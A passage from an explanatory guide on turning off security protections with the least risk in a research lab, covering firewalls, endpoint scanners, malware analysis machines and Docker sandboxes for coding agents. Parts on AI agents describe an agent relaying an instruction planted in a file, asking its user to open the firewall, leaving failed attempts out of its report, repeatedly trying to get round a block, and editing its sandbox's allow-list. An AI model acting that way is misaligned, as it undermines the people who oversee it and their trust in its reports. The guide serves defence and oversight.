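The copy also has to be separate from the real system. If it contains a real password, shares a folder with the researcher's computer or connects to the real mirror, turning off its protections can do damage outside it. The agent shouldn't have an account on the real firewall either, or it might make an experimental change there. If the administrator gets into the habit of installing the finished copy without reading the differences, the agent is in effect changing the real settings.

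The laboratory could combine these arrangements. The agent that does the researcher's work would have no access to the firewall or the monitoring. A second agent would test changes in a copy and propose them to the administrator. In an emergency, it could also block connections by itself for a few hours. Letting either agent loosen the real rules would save the administrator perhaps one decision a week, which isn't worth the risk.

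### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

The researcher could tell the agent to leave the monitoring alone, which is worth doing but doesn't replace a reference monitor, because an instruction can't check every attempt the agent makes. In the Claude Code study described earlier, one sentence about what the agent was authorised to do made a large difference. But the model's behaviour also depends on everything else it reads, including the task, error messages and any text that an attacker has planted. It may treat the instruction as not covering the present case, or lose track of it during a long job.

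If the agent's account lacks permission to change a setting, the operating system refuses the change however the model interprets its instructions. The researcher can test this beforehand by trying to change the setting from that account. Testing whether a model will obey an instruction is much harder. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The direction of the difference is reassuring, but nobody can assume that a rate measured in a test will hold in real work.

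Even a very obedient agent will occasionally fail given enough chances. Suppose it follows the instruction 99.9% of the time and meets 1,000 situations in which changing the setting would help. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. That is far too high for a protection that an attacker needs to get past only once.

Withholding a permission protects only the settings that somebody thought to restrict, and the agent may still be able to change those another way, such as by editing a script that the administrator will later run. Instructions can also cover things that permissions can't, such as which of two permitted changes the researcher would prefer. The agent should have both, and the instructions should explain that any block is deliberate and that the agent should stop and report it. Otherwise the agent may mistake the block for a fault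 and spend time trying to fix it.

### When the agent asks its user to do it

An agent that can't change a setting can still ask someone who can. The request may be reasonable, but it may also have come from an instruction planted in a file, which the agent passes on in its own words. The researcher would probably distrust a stranger's web page that told her to turn off the firewall, but she may be less suspicious when the same advice comes from an agent that has been helping her all morning.

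Suppose the agent reports that it can't install the charting library and asks her to have the firewall opened for an hour. Before she passes this on to the administrator, she should check a few things:

- **What the firewall blocked.** The firewall's own log shows this more reliably than the agent's account. If rule 4 blocked a connection to the package mirror on port 80, the agent used the wrong port and nobody needs to open anything. If it blocked a connection to 203.0.113.50, an address she doesn't recognise, she should stop the agent and find out why it tried to connect there.
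- **Where the idea came from.** She can ask the agent which file or message suggested the change, then read that text herself. If the suggestion came from a downloaded document, she should treat it as a request from whoever wrote the document.
- **What the agent has already tried.** An agent may leave failed attempts out of its report, so she should look at its record of commands. Repeated attempts to get round the block are a reason to end the session, even if the task is legitimate.
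- **Whether the task can be done another way.** The mirror may have another charting library, or the administrator could fetch this one himself.

She also shouldn't run a command the agent wrote for the purpose unless she understands every part of it. The command would run with her permissions, outside the agent's restrictions, and might change more than the agent mentioned. If a change is necessary, the administrator should make it himself, using the firewall's own settings page.

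If an administrator refuses an agent's request to change a protection, the refusal should hold for the rest of the task. An agent that can keep asking will eventually ask when the administrator is tired or in a hurry, so the software that runs the agent should block repeated requests for the same change and show them to the administrator.

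## How can a protection be turned off with the least risk?

The administrator can't refuse every request, because protections sometimes block legitimate work. Suppose the file store needs a disk-repair tool for half an hour every month. The tool writes directly to the disk, as some malware does, so the endpoint protection stops it. The tool's supplier tells users to turn the endpoint protection off first.

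The administrator can turn off a protection in seven steps, which correspond to controls in NIST's catalogue. CSF Tools' *CM-3* describes the basic control on changes. An organisation should review each proposed change, consider its effect on security, approve or reject it, and keep records. NIST wrote the catalogue for US federal agencies, but anyone may use it.

| Step | On the file store | NIST control |
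|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the cause | Read the log and reproduce the fault on a spare machine | CM-4(1), separate test environments |
| 2. Try a scoped exception | Permit this one tool and leave the scanner on | CM-6, approved deviations; for network traffic, SC-7(5), deny by default and allow by exception |
| 3. Choose a compensating control | Cut the file store off from the other machines | CM-4, impact analysis; SC-7(20), isolation of components |
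| 4. Ask a second person | The researcher approves a written request | CM-5(4), dual authorization |
| 5. Set an automatic end time | The scanner comes back on after 45 minutes | CM-5, change windows; SC-7(4), exceptions with a stated duration |
| 6. Keep the log elsewhere | Records go to the log collector | AU-9(2), storage on a separate physical system |
| 7. Restore and test | The scanner has to catch a harmless test file | CM-4(2), verification of controls |

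### Finding the cause

The endpoint protection's log should show which component stopped the tool and when. If the log has no entry for that time, the tool probably failed for another reason, such as a full disk, and turning the scanner off would not help.

If the log is unclear, the administrator can turn off one component at a time. In Microsoft's example, its network protection feature may be blocking a website. The administrator puts the computer into troubleshooting mode, turns off only that feature and tries the site again. If the site still doesn't open, the administrator should turn the feature back on before trying anything else. Someone who turns off three features at once won't know which one was responsible, and may leave all three off.

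It is better to run these experiments on a spare computer with the same scanner and an empty disk than on the file store. NIST says a test environment should be separate enough that nothing done there affects the real system and no real information accidentally enters the test environment.

### Writing a narrow exception

Some ways of identifying a tool in an exception are much safer than others. If the administrator enters only the file's name, any program with that name gets through. If he enters a folder, any program that somebody puts there gets through. A hash permits only one exact version, so the exception stops working when the supplier updates the tool, which is inconvenient but gives him a reason to check the new version. A rule based on the supplier's digital signature keeps working after updates, but also permits every other program the supplier has signed.

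The user can also limit the exception to the component that blocks the tool. If only behaviour monitoring blocks it, the scanner can keep checking files while the tool runs.

Exceptions also need protection. Microsoft warns that attackers often tamper with the list of items its antivirus software skips, so the administrator should keep a copy and compare it with the current list from time to time.

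An exception often solves the problem. Suppose it doesn't here, because the endpoint protection locks part of the disk whenever it is running. The protection then has to be off while the tool works.

### Replacing what the scanner did

Before turning the scanner off, the administrator should list what it was protecting against on this machine, and find a compensating control (a substitute safeguard) for each item:

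- Infected files could arrive from the workstation, so the internal firewall blocks every connection to the file store except the one that carries its records to the log collector.
- A program could encrypt or damage the files, so he copies them to a disk and unplugs it before the tool starts.
- The tool itself could be infected, so he compares its hash with the supplier's and scans it on another machine.

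Businesses that handle card payments have a similar rule. WithPCI's *5.3.5 Anti-malware mechanisms cannot be disabled or altered by users* reproduces the requirement. A business may turn off its malware protection only if managers authorise each case for a limited time and somebody documents it. The guidance suggests disconnecting the machine from the internet while the protection is off and running a full scan afterwards.

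The full scan is worth doing, but it can't fully replace the protection lost while the scanner was off, because the products in the AV-Comparatives test caught some malware only when it ran. The separate copy and the blocked connections therefore matter more.

### A second person, an end time and a log

The administrator has the access rights to do all this alone. NIST's control on dual authorization requires two qualified people to approve and carry out changes to the parts of the system that the organisation selects. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), dividing critical tasks between people helps to catch errors and means that two people would have to collude to hide a theft.

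In this laboratory the second person would be the researcher. She may not know much about firewalls, but she can judge a short written request listing which protection will be off, on which machine, why, until when, what will replace it and how they will know the protection is working again. If the administrator can't fill in one of those points, they should wait until he can. The PCI Security Standards Council also accepts other arrangements where one person has several roles, such as a separate account for each role. The administrator could do everyday work from an account with ordinary rights and sign in to the more powerful one only for changes like this.

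A researcher who approves the same request every month can start doing so without thinking, as can happen with a coding agent's permission requests. The researcher could instead approve the whole plan once a year and check each month only what has changed, such as the tool's version.

An emergency may justify acting alone. NIST drops the two-person rule for changes to audit records when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. The laboratory could let anybody unplug a machine without asking, because that only tightens protection, but loosening a protection can nearly always wait for a second person.

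The administrator should set an end time before turning the scanner off. Under NIST's control SC-7(4), written for outside telecommunications services, organisations are to document the need for each exception and how long the need will last, and to remove exceptions that are no longer justified. For the file store, the administrator can schedule the scanner to restart after 45 minutes. If the repair takes longer, he has to decide to extend the time. Because the tool needs administrator rights, it could cancel a timer on the same machine, so an alarm on the researcher's phone is a sensible backup.

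Microsoft's troubleshooting mode displays a warning when it is about to end, so the antivirus settings don't change unexpectedly in the middle of a job. But new settings from the security team and updates to the antivirus program don't take effect until the mode ends, so leaving it on for a long time can delay improvements unrelated to the original problem.

A tool with administrator rights could also alter the file store's own records, so the firewall keeps the connection to the log collector open. NIST gives the same reason for keeping records on a physically separate system, and adds that people with wide access rights can interfere with records of their own actions. The administrator also maintains the collector, so he could delete the evidence of a mistake. The laboratory could write the month's records to a disc that nobody can overwrite. A USB stick with a write-protect switch wouldn't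 meet NIST's standard, because somebody can flip the switch back.

The log should include the approved request, the times and a copy of the settings from before the change, but no passwords. HMCTS's *Agentic Coding*, guidance from the courts service of England and Wales, tells developers to assume that somebody may keep prompts and tool logs, and to leave secrets out of prompts. The same caution makes sense for anything sent to the log collector.

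### Restoring and testing

When the repair is finished, the administrator turns the scanner on, tests it, runs a full scan and only then reopens the firewall. If he reopened the firewall first, the file store would be back on the network with the scanner still off.

After a change, NIST asks for checks that the affected controls are implemented correctly, operating as intended and producing the desired result. A status page can help with the first check. Microsoft's antivirus software, for instance, has a command that reports whether real-time protection and tamper protection are on. To check the result, the administrator can copy to the file store a harmless test file that antivirus companies have agreed to detect. If the scanner doesn't react, the file store stays disconnected until somebody fixes the problem.

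The administrator should test a firewall with one connection that the rules forbid and one that they permit, because a firewall that blocks everything would pass the first test but stop the researcher's work.

The PCI Security Standards Council requires businesses to check all the relevant protections after a significant change, including those nobody meant to change. A repair might have started an unnecessary service or reset a password to the factory default. Businesses also need a written procedure for returning to a secure state if a change fails. For the file store, that means deciding beforehand who will restore the files from the copy and how long it will take.

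### Why six hours a year can mislead

If the scanner is off for thirty minutes a month, it is off for six of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.07% of the time.

That figure is useful for dangers that arrive at random. Suppose ten malicious files a year reach the file store, at times unrelated to the repairs, and the scanner stops all of them when it is on. The expected number arriving while it is off is 10 × 6 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.007 a year. At that rate, one would get through about every 146 years on average.

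The figure misleads if the risky act is the reason for the interruption. The administrator turns the scanner off in order to run a program, and if that program is malicious, it runs without the scanner every time. The length of the interruption then hardly matters. What matters is how likely the program is to be malicious. The chances in this table are only examples, and they assume a different program each month:

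| Chance that each program is malicious | Chance of running at least one malicious program in 12 months |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 50 | 21.5% |

When programs come from a doubtful source, as in the last row, the yearly risk is about 30 times the 0.7% risk from files that arrive at random. Turning protection off for five minutes instead of 30 would cut the risk from random files by five-sixths but barely change the risk from the programs.

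An attacker may also choose when the protection is turned off. One who persuades the administrator to turn the scanner off for five minutes will have the malicious file ready. Malware that gets in during those minutes can stay for months, so the harm can last much longer than the time without protection.

Disconnecting the file store prevents most random intrusions and stops a malicious tool from sending files elsewhere, but it doesn't stop the tool from destroying files on the disk. When a protection is turned off briefly to run a new program, checking the program beforehand and keeping a separate copy of the files are therefore more important than shortening the interruption by a few minutes.

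### A disposable machine for studying malware

Suppose the researcher learns that a model file she once downloaded contains malicious code, and she wants to know what it would have done. She has to watch it run, which the scanner would prevent. An exception for the file might let her store it, but behaviour monitoring could still stop the program as soon as it did anything suspicious, so the scanner has to be off on this machine.

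She shouldn't use her workstation, even for five minutes. The administrator takes an old laptop that holds nothing of value and creates a virtual machine on it, with the scanner off inside the virtual machine and on outside it. The compensating controls replace almost everything the scanner did:

- Neither the laptop nor the virtual machine has a network connection.
- The virtual machine shares no folders with the laptop.
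- It contains made-up research notes and passwords that work nowhere.
- The administrator saves a clean copy of it, so that he can start again after each test.

Before she opens the file, they try to reach another machine from the virtual machine. The attempt should fail. This test replaces the usual scanner test because the isolation is now the main protection.

NIST accepts either physical or software separation for a test environment, but an organisation that relies on software has to decide how strong that separation needs to be. Malware that exploited a flaw in the virtual machine software could reach the laptop, so the laptop should hold nothing but the test environment and should never go into the locked room. The administrator should erase it before anyone uses it for other work.

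The laptop, outside the virtual machine, records what the program does. The researcher copies her findings out by hand, because a disk could carry the malware with it. The administrator then deletes the virtual machine. The deletion serves as the end time, so nobody has to remember to turn the machine's scanner back on.

The decision here is to turn the scanner off for the virtual machine's whole short life, which is still far safer than turning it off on the file store for 0.07% of the year. However, some malware does nothing without an internet connection or if it detects a virtual machine, so an uneventful test wouldn't prove that the file was harmless.

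### The model server in the locked room

The model server takes about a minute to read a 30 GB file of weights. Suppose scanning adds another minute, and the researcher loads models 20 times a day. She loses 20 minutes a day, or about 83 hours over 250 working days. The room is locked and the outside line is unplugged, so she asks the administrator to turn the scanner off.

A user who suspects that a security scanner is slowing down model loading should first test this by loading the same model without and then with a temporary exception for its folder. If loading takes 120 seconds without the exception and 60 with it, the scanner is causing the delay. If it takes 120 and 115 seconds, the cause is probably the disk or the network, and the user should remove the exception.

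He also asks why she loads the model so often. If she could leave it in the server's memory all day, she would lose one minute instead of 20, without any change to the protection. Suppose she can't, because she compares several models that don't fit in memory together. The remaining choices differ mainly in what the scanner stops checking:

| Choice | Extra wait for each load | What the scanner misses |
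|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | About a minute | Nothing extra |
| Scan each file after it loads | Little or none | Malicious code that runs before the scan finishes |
| Skip the weights folder | None | Anything in that folder |
| Turn the scanner off | None | Everything on the server |

Microsoft's *Virus and Threat Protection in the Windows Security App* describes a version of the second choice. On a Dev Drive, a disk volume for software developers, Windows can postpone scanning a file until the computer has finished working on it. This would suit weights that contain only data, but not pickle files, which can run code as they load.

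The administrator excludes only the weights folder from scanning, as in the earlier example of a slow scanner. To compensate, he creates an account for adding models and removes everyone else's permission to write to the folder, including the agent's. He accepts only Safetensors and GGUF files, which he scans on the spare laptop outside the room before bringing them in. He then records each file's hash. Checking the hashes at every load would bring the delay back, so he schedules a check for Sunday nights.

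To test the exception, he puts the harmless test file in another folder, where the scanner should catch it, and then in the weights folder, where it shouldn't. If the scanner ignores the file in both folders, the exception is wider than he intended.

The log includes a date six months away when the two of them will decide whether the server still needs the exception. They should also review it if somebody starts using the server for other work. An automatic end time doesn't suit this case, because the delay would return when the exception expired.

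The locked door has very little to do with this decision. The exception is reasonable because the administrator controls what enters the folder.

### A coding agent on a work laptop

The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a trial that closely resembles the third case, in which software staff are testing Docker's sandboxes for coding agents. A developer's computer often holds passwords for cloud services, login keys and access to systems that other people depend on. The sandbox keeps the agent away from these and at first lets it connect only to common development services.

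The University of Cambridge tutorial *Using docker sbx to run Claude Code sandboxes* works through a blocked download. The developer asks the agent to fetch a software package from the university's GitLab server, and the agent gets the error "403 Forbidden". That message could mean that the sandbox blocked the request or that the server required a password. A developer who guessed wrong might give the agent a password it didn't need. The sandbox's log lists the server under blocked requests and shows that no rule permitted it, so the request never left the sandbox.

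Turning off the sandbox would be especially dangerous here because Claude Code runs inside it with permission requests bypassed. The developers bypass them because they rely on the sandbox to contain the agent. If somebody ran the agent the same way directly on the laptop, neither protection would be there to stop a planted instruction from getting at the login keys.

The quick solution is to type a command on the laptop that permits the university's two GitLab addresses. The agent can't do this itself, because the command doesn't exist inside the sandbox and the agent has no connection to the program that applies the policy. The command makes the download work, but the new rules apply to every sandbox on that laptop, including those for other projects. The rules also have random identifiers instead of names, and a colleague with the same problem has to solve it again.

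The better solution is to list the two addresses in a file in the project's code repository, so that the rules apply only to that project's sandboxes. A developer adds an address through a merge request, the usual way of proposing a change to shared code. A colleague approves the address as part of the review that happens anyway, and the repository records who added it and when.

In the tutorial, the developer also tests the change by deleting the two temporary rules and the old sandbox, then creating a new sandbox from the file. If the download works after that, the file must have allowed it. If the temporary rules had stayed in place, the download would have worked even if the file contained a mistake.

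One weakness of this arrangement, which the University of Cambridge acknowledges, is that the agent can edit the list, because it is an ordinary file in the project folder. An added address takes effect the next time somebody creates the sandbox, which could be before any colleague has seen the merge request. The developer should check that file for changes before creating a new sandbox, or keep the approved copy somewhere the agent can't write.

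The two addresses also permit uploads, although the developer wanted only a download. If this package needs a key, the key should therefore be read-only.

The sandbox stays on, and the developer adds the addresses to the project's list, which takes a few minutes and a short review. If the project needs the package only once, a temporary rule is enough, as long as somebody deletes it the same day.

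Cambridge calls its guides provisional and expects them to change. The guides contain no figures on how often reviewers catch a bad address, and a reviewer who sees a dozen additions a week may stop reading the additions. The method's clearest advantage is that a colleague can check what the sandbox is allowed to reach without using the developer's laptop.

### When the protection should stay on

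The administrator should leave the protection on when nobody knows what caused the block, even if the researcher is impatient. He can't write a narrow exception for an unknown program or choose a substitute protection against a danger he hasn't identified. A scanner that suddenly blocks a familiar tool may also be right, because somebody could have replaced the tool with an infected copy.

He should also leave the protection on while the machine holds working credentials or personal data. Restoring the machine from a copy doesn't recover a stolen password or make leaked medical records private again. The PCI Security Standards Council similarly bars real card numbers from test systems unless those systems have all the protection of the live system. The laboratory can often remove this risk by moving the data elsewhere and cancelling the credentials first.

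An urgent request from a stranger is another reason to refuse, whether it comes by telephone, in an email or on a web page. Urgency can lead an administrator to act without involving a second person or recording the change in the log. *How to Disable Windows Defender on Windows 11 Safely*, a guide from the security software company Gridinsoft, advises readers to stop and scan the computer if the instruction to turn protection off permanently comes from a pirated program or fake installer. If a caller claims to work for a supplier, the administrator can ring the supplier on a number he already has. An urgent request from an AI agent deserves the same suspicion, because the agent may be passing on a stranger's request.

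The protection should stay on if the laboratory can't restore the system, for example because it has no recent backup or no record of the current settings, or because the only person who can turn the protection back on is about to leave for the weekend. The administrator should restore at least one file from the backup before turning the protection off, because people often discover that a backup doesn't work on the day they need it.
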